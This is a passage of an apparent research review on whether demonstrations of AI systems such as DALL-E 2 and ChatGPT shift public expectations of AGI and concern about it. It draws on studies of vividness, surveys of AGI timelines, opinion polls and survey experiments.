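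This is weaker evidence against projection than it looks. Participants who saw the tool fail on simple diagrams also saw it succeed on complex ones. Projection makes the failures look worse and the successes look better, so the two effects may cancel out. In the Rasch model, the simplest standard model for scoring tests, they cancel exactly, because when everyone takes the same test, only the number of right answers affects the estimate of a person's ability. Viewers who treated the tool just like a human test-taker could therefore have made the same bids in both groups. The effects would not cancel in a demonstration that showed only successes on hard tasks.

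Other recent work mostly supports the idea that people judge AI by human standards:

- *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that participants predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI's.
- *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people overestimate how much AI helps with simple tasks, which fits the overconfidence about easy problems that Dreyfuss and Raux observed.
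- *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites earlier research in which people tended to decide outright that a language model can or can't do something, and expected more from human-like interfaces.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) reports that, in controlled simulations, beliefs about an AI carried over between different tasks and were slow to change, as though users were judging a single agent. This conflicts with what Vafa and colleagues found about how far beliefs spread, possibly because people generalise more about an assistant they use repeatedly than about an unnamed model that has answered one question.

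### Whether vivid material persuades

The 2022 proposer preferred pictures for their gut-level force. Psychologists call material vivid when it is concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the audience's own experience. They have tested for decades whether vivid material persuades people better than plain material. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence in 1982 and judged the effect "weak if existent at all". Kisielius and Sternthal agreed in *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) that vividness often made no difference, but added that it could also help or hurt persuasion.

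Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and found that vivid messages were modestly more persuasive than plain ones. The difference in attitudes was 0.31 standard deviations, which means the average person who saw a vivid message was more persuaded than about 62% of those who saw a plain one. Without the outlying studies, the difference fell to 0.17 standard deviations and the percentage to about 57%.

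Even these figures may be too high. Blondé and Girandola had to leave out studies that reported a non-significant result without means and standard deviations. They considered publication bias unlikely because a test for it wasn't significant, but the test came close (p = .07 for attitudes) and their plots were lopsided in the way such bias would produce. Most participants were students, and nearly all the messages were about health or products.

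Vividness helped more in experiments where people remembered more of the message, though only eight experiments had the data to check this for attitudes. It also changed attitudes more when the topic was pleasant. The best-known explanation for its failures is that vivid details distract people from the argument. In one experiment, people who heard a concrete version of an editorial agreed with it less than people who heard an abstract version, and the researchers thought the colourful details had distracted them. If so, vividness should work better when the vivid details are part of the argument. Blondé and Girandola found no support for this across 31 experiments, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

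In two experiments, people rated a vivid message as more persuasive than a plain one, although it hadn't changed their attitudes any more. Someone who chooses a demonstration because it feels powerful could likewise overestimate how much it will change people's minds.

Most of the material in these experiments illustrates an argument, as a photograph might illustrate the case for giving up smoking. A DALL-E 2 picture is itself very direct evidence that AI can draw. Its bearing on when AGI will arrive is much less obvious, so a viewer could remember the corgi on the beach and forget the accompanying argument about timelines. Kisielius and Sternthal's theory raises another difficulty. It holds that vividness strengthens whatever thoughts the material brings to mind, favourable or unfavourable, and a charming picture may mainly bring to mind how charming AI is.

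### What can shrink the effect afterwards

People who are impressed by a demonstration may later decide that the task never needed intelligence. This is the AI effect in Larry Tesler's sense. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who wrote in 1948 that whether something seems intelligent depends as much on the observer's state of mind and training as on the thing itself. He added that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are less tempted to call it intelligent. Gonçalves thinks this is one reason Turing wanted ordinary people as judges in his test, since experts would explain the machine's success away. Gonçalves also describes the opposite error, the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot in which people saw intelligence that wasn't there.

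This is a historical argument, and Gonçalves doesn't measure how often people redefine intelligence. The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin came closer to measuring this. They had noticed that as AlphaGo beat the best Go players, people tended to start talking about what AI still couldn't do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that they had about 800 people read an article about either advances in AI or the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rate how essential 20 traits are to being human. Readers of the AI article gave higher ratings to traits that AI seemed to lack, such as morality and a sense of humor. But they didn't lower their ratings of logic, language or the other traits that people share with AI, although Santoro and Monin had predicted they would.

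Santoro and Monin also call their finding the "AI effect", but it differs somewhat from Tesler's. They asked what makes people human rather than what counts as intelligence, and their participants read about AI without seeing it do anything. Their result is still some evidence that people don't automatically devalue an ability once a machine has it. Devaluing an ability can also be reasonable, as it was for chess after Deep Blue won by narrow methods.

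People seem to mark down work made by AI. *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes research in which readers judged writing more harshly if they believed AI had produced it, and this was very hard to change. Research summarised by New York University's Stern School of Business found that people who saw creative work with an AI label felt more confident that they could do something similar than people who thought a human had made it. If viewers feel they could have made the work themselves, they no longer count it as a difficult achievement.

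Another reason to expect a smaller effect later is that the novelty may wear off. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin ask whether people will become inured to advances in AI, but they don't answer the question. Their participants had read the articles before ChatGPT became well known. To measure fading, researchers would have to question the same viewers again weeks or months after a demonstration. Research on vividness gives some reason to doubt that the effect always shrinks, since one experiment that Blondé and Girandola cite found no immediate influence on judgement, only a delayed one.

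Experiments show that people tend to underestimate exponential growth. A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 1,024 after ten years, but someone who sees it go from 1 to 2 and expects it to keep rising by 1 a year will predict 11. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* describes experiments by Nathan Meikle, who found that this bias leads people to underestimate AI. He also found that people rejected the unpleasant implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. The second problem is harder to fix, because a better graph can correct the arithmetic but may not make people accept the conclusion.

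People's tendency to underestimate exponential growth matters most when they use what AI can do now to predict when AGI will arrive. A viewer could judge DALL-E 2's abilities perfectly and still expect each of the next ten years to bring the same amount of progress. But this tendency misleads people about AI only where AI improves exponentially. The length of tasks AI can complete has grown roughly exponentially, while a score out of 100 can't keep doubling.

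### What this predicts for DALL-E 2 and GPT-3

Most adults can write a passable paragraph, as GPT-3 could, but very few could paint a photorealistic teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square, as DALL-E 2 did. GPT-3 also failed at some tasks that people find easy, while most people saw only selected DALL-E 2 pictures. If people project human difficulty onto AI, DALL-E 2 should therefore impress them more.

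Vafa and colleagues' findings suggest that GPT-3 will change people's minds about more of what AI can do than a system that draws will, because many office tasks resemble something GPT-3 has done, while drawing looks unrelated to most intellectual work. GPT-3's output also reads like a person talking, so people may be more inclined to judge it as they would a person.

Based on these findings, DALL-E 2 should raise people's expectations of AI more than GPT-3 does at visual tasks, while GPT-3 should raise them more at tasks like summarising a contract or planning a project. If people's AGI timelines depend on how broad they think AI's abilities are, GPT-3 should shorten those timelines more, and the 2022 proposer was wrong to rank it second.

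A researcher could test this by randomly assigning people to see a random sample of outputs from either GPT-3 or DALL-E 2, or to read a plain description of what one of the systems can do. Before, afterward and a month later, everyone would estimate AI's chances of succeeding at a range of tasks and give a year for AGI under a fixed definition. The prediction would be wrong if DALL-E 2 raised expectations about contracts and planning as much as GPT-3 did. Comparing people who saw outputs with people who read descriptions would show how much seeing the outputs adds, but if the true effect is only 0.17 standard deviations, the researcher would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

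The researcher would also need people who have seen little of newer AI, since neither system would surprise anyone else now. Such people may react differently from others. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found signs that failures on easy tasks put people off more than failures on hard tasks, but only among people who rarely or never followed AI-related content.

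## When the public expects AGI, before and after the demonstrations

Most of the 2,000 Americans surveyed in 2018 for *High-level machine intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019) expected human-level machines much sooner than the century that the 2022 proposer believed people expect for dangerous AI. Zhang and Dafoe told respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists once machines can do almost every task that matters to today's economy better than the median human can. The definition excluded tasks that law or custom reserves for people, such as serving on a jury. Respondents then gave the probability that HLMI would exist within 10, 20 and 50 years.

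| HLMI by | A quarter of respondents gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 54% | 70% |
| 2038 | 50% | 70% | 88% |
| 2068 | 70% | 88% | 97% |

About three quarters of the sample thought HLMI was at least as likely as not to exist by 2038. Zhang and Dafoe also pooled the answers using the method AI Impacts had applied to AI researchers' answers in 2016. The pooled forecasts reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 2026 for the public and 2061 for the researchers.

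Part of this 35-year gap may come from the questions, because the AI researchers had to imagine machines that beat all humans at all tasks, a much higher bar than beating the median human at almost all of them. Zhang and Dafoe thought the gap was too large for this to explain, and said a pilot survey in July 2017 had produced similar results with the researchers' definition. But the wording they print for the pilot describes computers with "the intelligence of an average human being", so the pilot didn't test the higher bar. A study by Toby Walsh, which they cite, is more helpful because it covered both groups. The median AI expert gave an even chance by 2061 and the median reader of a news article about AI gave an even chance by 2039, which is still a gap of 22 years.

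The pooling method may also have made the public's date look firmer than it was. It fits a curve to each person's three answers, and the curve always eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent the view that HLMI will never come.

The proposer could reply that people may name an early date when a pollster asks for one and treat AI as science fiction the rest of the time. The 2018 answers partly support this. Only 12% of respondents expected HLMI to be extremely bad, possibly to the point of human extinction, while 31% favoured developing it, 27% were against and 29% were neutral. The typical respondent thought HLMI would probably arrive within ten years and wasn't very alarmed. If people were calm because they thought HLMI was far off, these respondents should have been much more worried.

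A sample of the public can't represent the officials and specialists the proposer wanted to reach, and AI researchers did give late dates. The 195 public respondents with degrees in computer science or engineering were also slightly more cautious than the rest. Their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2068 was 73%, compared with 88% for the others.

### Surveys after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following summer, the Sentience Institute asked 1,099 US adults in its AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey how many years away several kinds of AI were. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat et al., 2025) reports that, excluding people who answered "never", the median estimate was two years for AGI, five for human-level AI and five for superintelligence.

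The pooled forecast from 2018 was 2026. Two years from mid-2023 is 2025, and five years is 2028. If the two surveys are comparable at all, the expected date hardly changed, and the wait got shorter mainly because five years had passed.

Public First, a polling company, also found early dates. In one of its US polls, respondents on average expected human-level AGI between 2023 and 2029, while a British sample expected it between 2030 and 2039. But in a Public First (2025) survey, just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. This result is hard to reconcile with a public that, two years earlier, had expected AGI by 2025.

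Swedes were even more sceptical. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 adults, out of a random sample of 4,046 invited, between June and October 2024. Only 28.4% of respondents thought AI would lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans, and about 12% expected this within ten years. Yet 82.6% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs.

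The newest of these surveys comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute runs with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the US public. In April and May 2026 it used a demanding definition of AGI, under which a commercially available system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and expected this in 2050 if it happened at all. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

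The institute's summary gives those AGI dates only for the two specialist groups. The closest figure for the public is about software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The public's median date for AI to do these tasks with 80% success was 2037, compared with 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public's date was seven years later than the experts', whereas in 2018 the public had expected earlier dates than the experts by decades.

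One possible reason is that the task was so specific. People who hear "human-level AI" can picture something fairly modest, while a stated task length and success rate leave less room for interpretation. The public's specific forecasts also tend to be cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that the general public and superforecasters had both expected too little, while AI experts were more accurate.

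LEAP repeated one question from the summer of 2025, but it was about AI's impact by 2040, not the date of AGI. Panelists rated AI on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose less, from 7.18 to 7.25.

### Why the figures clash

Nationality alone can't explain why the American public expects AGI in two years while the Swedish public mostly doesn't expect it at all. The surveys also described different things and allowed different answers.

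| Survey | What has to exist | How respondents could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | Machines better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks | A probability for each of three dates |
| AIMS, 2023 | "AGI" or "human-level AI", with no definition | Already, a number of years, or never |
| Fors Connolly and colleagues, 2024 | Computers or robots that do all types of jobs as well as humans | Yes or no, then one of six time ranges if yes |
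| LEAP, 2026 | A system that beats top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | A probability by 2100, then a year if it happens |

The form of the answer probably matters more than the strictness of the definition. The Swedish definition is strict because it includes plumbing and nursing as well as office work, but the 2018 definition also included physical work, and Americans still gave it a 54% chance of being met within ten years. The Swedish researchers let people reject the whole idea by ticking one box before mentioning dates. AIMS began its question with "If you had to guess", and people without an opinion still had to choose either a number, "already" or "never".

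AIMS itself shows how much this can matter. In its main 2023 survey, 1,169 people answered two questions about sentient AI, meaning AI that can have positive and negative experiences. One asked whether AI could ever be sentient and included a "not sure" option, which 38.0% chose, while 23.8% said it never could. The other asked how many years away sentient AI was, with no "not sure" option, and only 10.0% said never. So at least 14% of the sample ruled out sentient AI in one answer but, in the other, gave a date for it or said that it already existed.

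How analysts treat answers of "never" can change the headline figure. Suppose nine people are asked how many years away AGI is. Five answer 2, 2, 5, 10 and 30, and four answer "never". The median is 30 years if the "never" answers are counted as the latest, and 5 years if they are excluded.

The second method can also move in the wrong direction when people change their minds:

| | Median of all nine | Median of those who give a date |
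|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 30 years | 5 years |
| The person who said 30 years now says never | Never | 3.5 years |
| One person who said never now says 40 years | 30 years | 7.5 years |

In the last row, a demonstration has persuaded someone that AGI is possible, as the 2022 proposer wanted. The median among those who give a date moves later, because this person gives a late one. In the middle row, someone has become more sceptical, and the same median moves earlier. A pollster tracking the effect of demonstrations would do better to report the share of all respondents who expect AGI by each of several dates. This is close to the range Adamczewski prefers for surveys of AI researchers.

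In the Swedish survey, leaving out the people who don't expect AGI would raise the share expecting it within ten years from 12% to roughly 42%. The effect is probably smaller in AIMS. If about 10% of respondents said "never" to AGI, as they did to sentient AI, removing them would only shift the median from the 50th percentile of the whole sample to the 45th. The two-year median must mostly have other causes, which are that the survey didn't define AGI, that it had no "not sure" option, and that some respondents think AGI has already arrived.

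LEAP's median expert date of 2050 is also conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The experts' median probability of that was 80%, so a forecaster who held both median views would give AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%). The experts' median date for a 75% chance, under the same condition, was 2065, so this forecaster would reach a 50% chance only in the late 2050s.

Asking what the panel will agree on gives LEAP's organisers something they can score later, but it has the further drawback of asking about opinions of AI instead of AI itself. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that this had led to a mistake with another question. LEAP had asked what percentage of its panelists would in 2030 choose "rapid" to describe AI progress, and its write-up presented the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The two can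 differ a lot, since a forecaster might think rapid progress has only a 10% chance and still expect 25% of the panel to choose that label. The post also argues that many respondents probably misread the long, complex question. LEAP's team corrected the wording of its document but maintained that its main findings were unaffected.

### Answers made up on the spot

Many people had probably never thought about a date for AGI until a survey asked for one, and some of their answers suggest this. The AIMS sample expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although the two terms usually mean much the same thing, and expected superintelligence at the same time as human-level AI. In Sweden, 33.9% thought AI would lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, but only 28.4% expected machines that could do every job as well as a person. Someone could hold both views if they thought a machine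 could outwit humanity but still be unable to do some manual jobs. More likely, some respondents judged each scenario by how familiar or plausible it sounded.

Others may have a definite view that pollsters wouldn't expect, which is that human-level AI already exists. YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* reports that 33% of Americans thought AI could already think better than the average person, 25% thought it was about as good, and 29% thought it was worse. For the first two groups, human-level AI has arguably arrived, so they could sensibly give a timeline of zero, which no demonstration can shorten.

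Improvised answers can still be useful in a comparison. If two random halves of a sample both guess, and only one half has seen a demonstration, the difference between their guesses measures an effect of the demonstration. But improvised answers can't establish how far away people normally think AGI is. The 2018 survey shows at most that Americans, when asked, don't place it a century away. The Swedish survey suggests that where the public is sceptical, the more common view may be that AGI won't happen, and anyone trying to shorten timelines would first have to persuade these people that it will.

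### Speed and worry are different questions

Pollsters ask whether AI is moving too fast far more often than they ask when AGI will arrive. The AP-NORC Center polled 2,140 US adults on 24–28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly.

These answers compare the pace of AI with the pace people would like. Someone who expects AGI in 2090 can think AI is developing too fast because it is already taking jobs, while someone who expects AGI in 2028 and looks forward to it can think the pace is fine. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans in the same poll gave that answer. This split fits this reading, since there is no obvious reason why Democrats would have seen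 AI develop faster than Republicans did.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. This question comes closer to measuring what a demonstration should affect, because people surprised by fast progress should shorten their timelines. But respondents had to remember what they used to expect, and few would have written it down.

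Worry about AI is widespread, but much of it has little to do with AGI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Later that month, the Quinnipiac University Poll found 73% very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Shorter AGI timelines would mostly affect the second fear, since people can already misuse existing AI.

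High concern can also go with a fairly low estimate of danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports how likely respondents in LEAP's next wave thought it was that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The public gave 35%, the median expert 62% and the median superforecaster 70%. A 35% chance can reasonably worry many people, but these figures suggest that a poll showing 73% concern doesn't mean the public expects more danger than the specialists do.

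### Questions asked more than once

Repeating a survey question can show a change in opinion if the wording and sampling stay the same. AIMS is useful for this because its main survey ran in November and December 2021, before DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT were released, and again in April and May 2023.

Unfortunately, the researchers changed the wording of the one question that asked how many years away sentient AI was. The answers became significantly earlier, but Anthis and colleagues advise caution about the comparison. Other questions kept their wording:

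- The average probability that AI would be sentient within 100 years rose significantly, to 64.1%.
- The average rating of how far AI can think analytically rose from 62.7 to 67.1 out of 100.
- The share who thought AI might harm them personally rose from 50.7% to 58.7%.
- The share who thought some existing AI was already sentient didn't change significantly, and stood at 18.8% in 2023.

As the 2022 proposal would predict, people came to think AI more capable, expected more of it in future and worried about it more. Still, the changes in perceived ability were modest for a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the world's fastest-growing app. As with the surveys of AI researchers, ChatGPT isn't the only possible cause. Between the two waves, a Google engineer announced that a company chatbot was sentient and lost his job, and prominent researchers and executives called for a six-month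 pause in developing advanced AI. AIMS also surveyed different people each time, so it can't show which individuals changed their minds or what they had seen.

In survey series that began after ChatGPT's release, public opinion doesn't simply track AI's progress. Public First found that 55% of Americans expected AI to reach a human level of intelligence by the end of the 2030s, compared with 56% the year before. Gallup (2026) reports that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. AI improved throughout those years, so better AI doesn't always make people more worried.

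The answers to YouGov's repeated question about the end of humanity are even harder to explain by capability alone. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could cause it. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the figures were 61% and 44%. Both groups lived through the same releases, so a demonstration can evidently leave a large part of its audience no more concerned than before. The more likely explanation for the difference is that politics affected how each group reacted, though the groups may instead have used AI differently or seen different news about it.

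Comparing different pollsters is riskier because their answer options can differ. In 2023, 48.9% of the AIMS sample said AI development was too fast, compared with 64% in AP-NORC's 2026 poll. Most of this apparent 15-point rise could come from AIMS offering a "not sure" option that AP-NORC did not. In the AIMS survey, 18.6% chose that option, and 60% of those who had a view said development was too fast. Nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose one of the three substantive answers.

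Even one pollster's results can change within weeks. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported on 14 May that 71% held this view in an Economist/YouGov poll. In the poll of 29 May to 1 June, the share was 65% (YouGov, 2026), though AI progress had hardly slowed in between. Someone who had demonstrated an impressive new system to the public in early May could have concluded from these two polls that it had reassured people.

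A poll can also miss a real effect. AP-NORC's margin of error was 2.9 percentage points, so two polls of that precision can't reliably detect a change smaller than about 4 points. If one adult in ten sees a demonstration and a fifth of those viewers change their answer, the national figure moves by 2 points, which is too small for the polls to detect reliably.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

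On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported that month. This was a much stronger demonstration of reasoning than anything available in 2022, and its clear date should make any effect on public estimates of AGI easier to look for.

The AP-NORC, CBS News and Quinnipiac polls can't measure a reaction to the release. AP-NORC published its poll two days later, but its interviews had ended on 28 September, and the other two polls came out before the release.

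On 30 October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Even if every interview had taken place after the release, this wouldn't be a sign of new alarm, because 62.9% of adults in the 2023 AIMS supplement already supported banning AGI smarter than humans. The questions and samples differ, so opposition may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

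YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans on 21 November whether AI would be able to solve mathematics problems that the best human mathematicians can't. By then AI had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. A respondent who answered no had either not heard about those results or not believed them, so the question is a better test of whether the results reached people than of whether they changed when people expected AGI. To measure that change, YouGov would have needed to ask people in September when they expected AGI, using a fixed definition, and then ask the same people again in November.

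## What experiments find when people are shown or told about AI progress

Unlike the polls, a survey experiment can isolate the effect of a demonstration, because the researcher decides at random who sees which material.

A British experiment from July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out, is probably the closest thing to a test of a demonstration. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, gave 1,041 working-age adults three office tasks: improving a rude and badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, judging how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answering questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The researchers encouraged 504 people, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Afterwards everyone answered the same questions about AI, jobs and policy.

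The researchers had preregistered predictions that the people who used ChatGPT would fear more for their jobs and think worse of AI, but neither happened.

| Statement | Share agreeing among people told not to use ChatGPT | Difference among people encouraged to use it |
|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points |
| The government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points |
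| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points |
| Products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points |
| A machine or program is likely to replace me at work within five years | 19.1% | −2.7 points (could be chance) |
| I am likely to lose my job within five years for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 points (could be chance) |

Half an hour with ChatGPT made people less concerned about AI and less supportive of limits on it. The share who saw AI as a threat to humanity fell by about 0.2 standard deviations, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 16 percentage points. This counts against the 2022 proposal, which depends on a demonstration making people more concerned.

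The experiment says nothing about timelines, because the researchers didn't ask about them. Some participants may have come away expecting AGI sooner and looking forward to it, like Roose's technology optimists. Others may have been reassured by ChatGPT's weaknesses. At the end of the survey, participants wrote a few lines about what matters most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. People who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about coping with job losses. (The researchers first had to remove 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group encouraged to use it.)

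Using a tool also differs from watching a demonstration. ChatGPT was helping these people with tedious work, and the best tenth of each group earned a bonus, so they had reasons to like it. A person could also do the tasks perfectly without AI. If people judge how hard a task is for a machine by how hard it is for humans, as Dreyfuss and Raux found, a tidied-up email should impress them much less than a feat few humans could manage.

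### Who took part

Everyone in the experiment already had a ChatGPT account, because the researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey. To find such people, YouGov asked 34,211 adults in spring 2023 whether they had used it. About 82% had never used it, and only 5,350 had their own account. The final sample was about two-thirds male, and 79% had a degree.

Haslberger and colleagues argue that this makes their estimates conservative, because any "wow" effect should be stronger in people who have never seen the technology. That is a fair point about the size of the effect, but its direction could differ too. People who signed up for ChatGPT within months of its release were probably well disposed towards it, and the other 82% might have found it alarming. This concern is somewhat weaker because many of the account holders barely used ChatGPT. Only 30% used it weekly and 23% said they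 never did, and the results were similar when the researchers left out the frequent users.

Reactions may differ between men and women. Using ChatGPT raised agreement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks by 10 points among men and by about 1 point among women. The sample included only 335 women, though, so this difference could be due to chance.

Using ChatGPT made people less favourable to limits on AI but more favourable to government help for workers. Their support for state-provided training rose by 0.21 points on a five-point scale, and they placed themselves slightly further to the left politically. Support for job guarantees and unemployment benefits also rose, but less clearly. The researchers attribute this to people expecting AI to be good for them personally while worrying about how others would cope. The journal version, *Rage against the machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and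 Bhatia, 2025), puts most of the emphasis on policies such as training. For someone worried about AGI, though, limits on AI matter a good deal more than retraining schemes.

The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) warns that its results reflect AI as it was in mid-2023. The researchers think people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely. Repeating the study with a current model could produce different results.

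### Telling people a date

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 US adults responded to a forecast of AI progress rather than a demonstration. Three randomly chosen groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to nursing. One group read that this "transformative AI" would arrive in 2026, another in 2030 and the third in 2060. A control group read no forecast.

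UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) found that the shorter timelines generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, and didn't raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three forecasts, reading a forecast raised concern about technological unemployment somewhat but had no detectable effect on policy preferences.

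UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the forecast for 2060 significantly raised worry about job loss by itself. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval. The result doesn't prove that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 one, since two effects of nearly the same size can fall on opposite sides of the threshold for significance. But it doesn't support the idea that an earlier date is more alarming.

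The evidence suggests that people responded weakly to early dates because they didn't believe the forecasts, rather than because they believed them and didn't mind. The forecasts barely changed respondents' own estimates of when jobs would be automated. If a forecast of 2026 convinced one reader in ten, and each convinced reader became more concerned by half a standard deviation, the average for the whole group would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations. Menon and Zhang had about 610 people in each group, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, so they would probably have missed such a small effect. Their experiment is good evidence that telling people a date doesn't make them adopt it, but much weaker evidence about what people would do if they came to expect AGI soon.

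Some readers may already have expected advanced AI before the forecast dates. The typical American in the 2018 survey thought human-level machines would probably exist by 2028. Someone with that view who reads that experts expect transformative AI in 2060 would have a reason to lengthen their timeline. It's hard to say how many of Menon and Zhang's respondents were in this position, because "human-level machines" and "transformative AI" are defined differently. Menon and Zhang could have found out by asking everyone for a date both before and after the forecast.

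### When information does get through

Disbelief can't fully explain why information about automation fails to change policy preferences. Haslberger and colleagues describe an earlier series of studies, published by Zhang in 2022, in which information about the risk of automation changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. This was true whether the information was about automation in general or their own job. Opinions on a basic income or retraining also depend on views about taxes, welfare and what people deserve, which facts about automation don't change.

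Accurate information can calm people who already fear the worst. In *The End of Work Feels Near*, Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) surveyed people in the US and Germany and found that most saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. They then gave a random group scientific findings on how automation was likely to affect the labour market. Concern fell, though the response depended on what people had believed beforehand.

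These experiments show how people handle information about AI progress, but they are an imperfect guide to concern about AGI because they are all about work. A respondent who is calm about losing a job to a machine might still be frightened by a system that nobody can control, and a basic income would do nothing about that lack of control.

### Political speeches and petitions

A message that argues for a point of view has more effect than a date alone, at least for a while. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in October and November 2024 with 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy. Participants read either no statement or a fictitious politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about how automation and AI would affect the economy.

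Among participants shown no statement, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised this by 6.7 points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. These effects may depend on unusually careful reading, because participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue, unlike people who hear a talk or scroll past a post. The effects were about twice as large among participants who made fewer than three mistakes.

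The researchers also offered participants a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. The pessimistic statement did not detectably change how many people were willing to sign one, even though it had made them want more intervention. The optimistic and balanced statements each lowered willingness by about 3 points. Nearly 43% of all participants said they would sign, but only about 3% did when given a link at the end of the survey.

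About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences between the groups in their demand for intervention (p = .80). The effect had apparently faded, though the follow-up was a little too small to be sure. Reliably detecting a difference of 6.7 points (about 0.14 standard deviations) takes around 820 people per group, and the follow-up averaged about 750. The researchers would probably have missed an effect half as large. They also point out that much had happened in the meantime, including Donald Trump's election and the fall of the German government.

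The first part of their survey suggests that most people know little about how AI works before they see such messages. Only 24% of the control group chose prediction when asked whether language models work by prediction, by fixed rules or by copying the way the brain thinks. People guessing at random would have scored 33%.

### Arguments about existential risk

Two small studies, one of specialists and one of people on a bookshop's mailing list, asked about the dangers the 2022 proposer had in mind.

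Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and gave each of them one of four short readings at random:

- Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on why advanced AI might be hard to align with human aims.
- Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, which is mainly about technologies other than AI.
- A vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*.
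- A WIRED article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk, as a baseline.

The experts rated nine statements before and after reading, including "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", with AGI defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Before reading, 42% agreed with that statement. Afterwards, answers across the survey shifted slightly towards more concern, but the shift was too small to distinguish from chance. The frightening scenario had about the same effect as the WIRED article.

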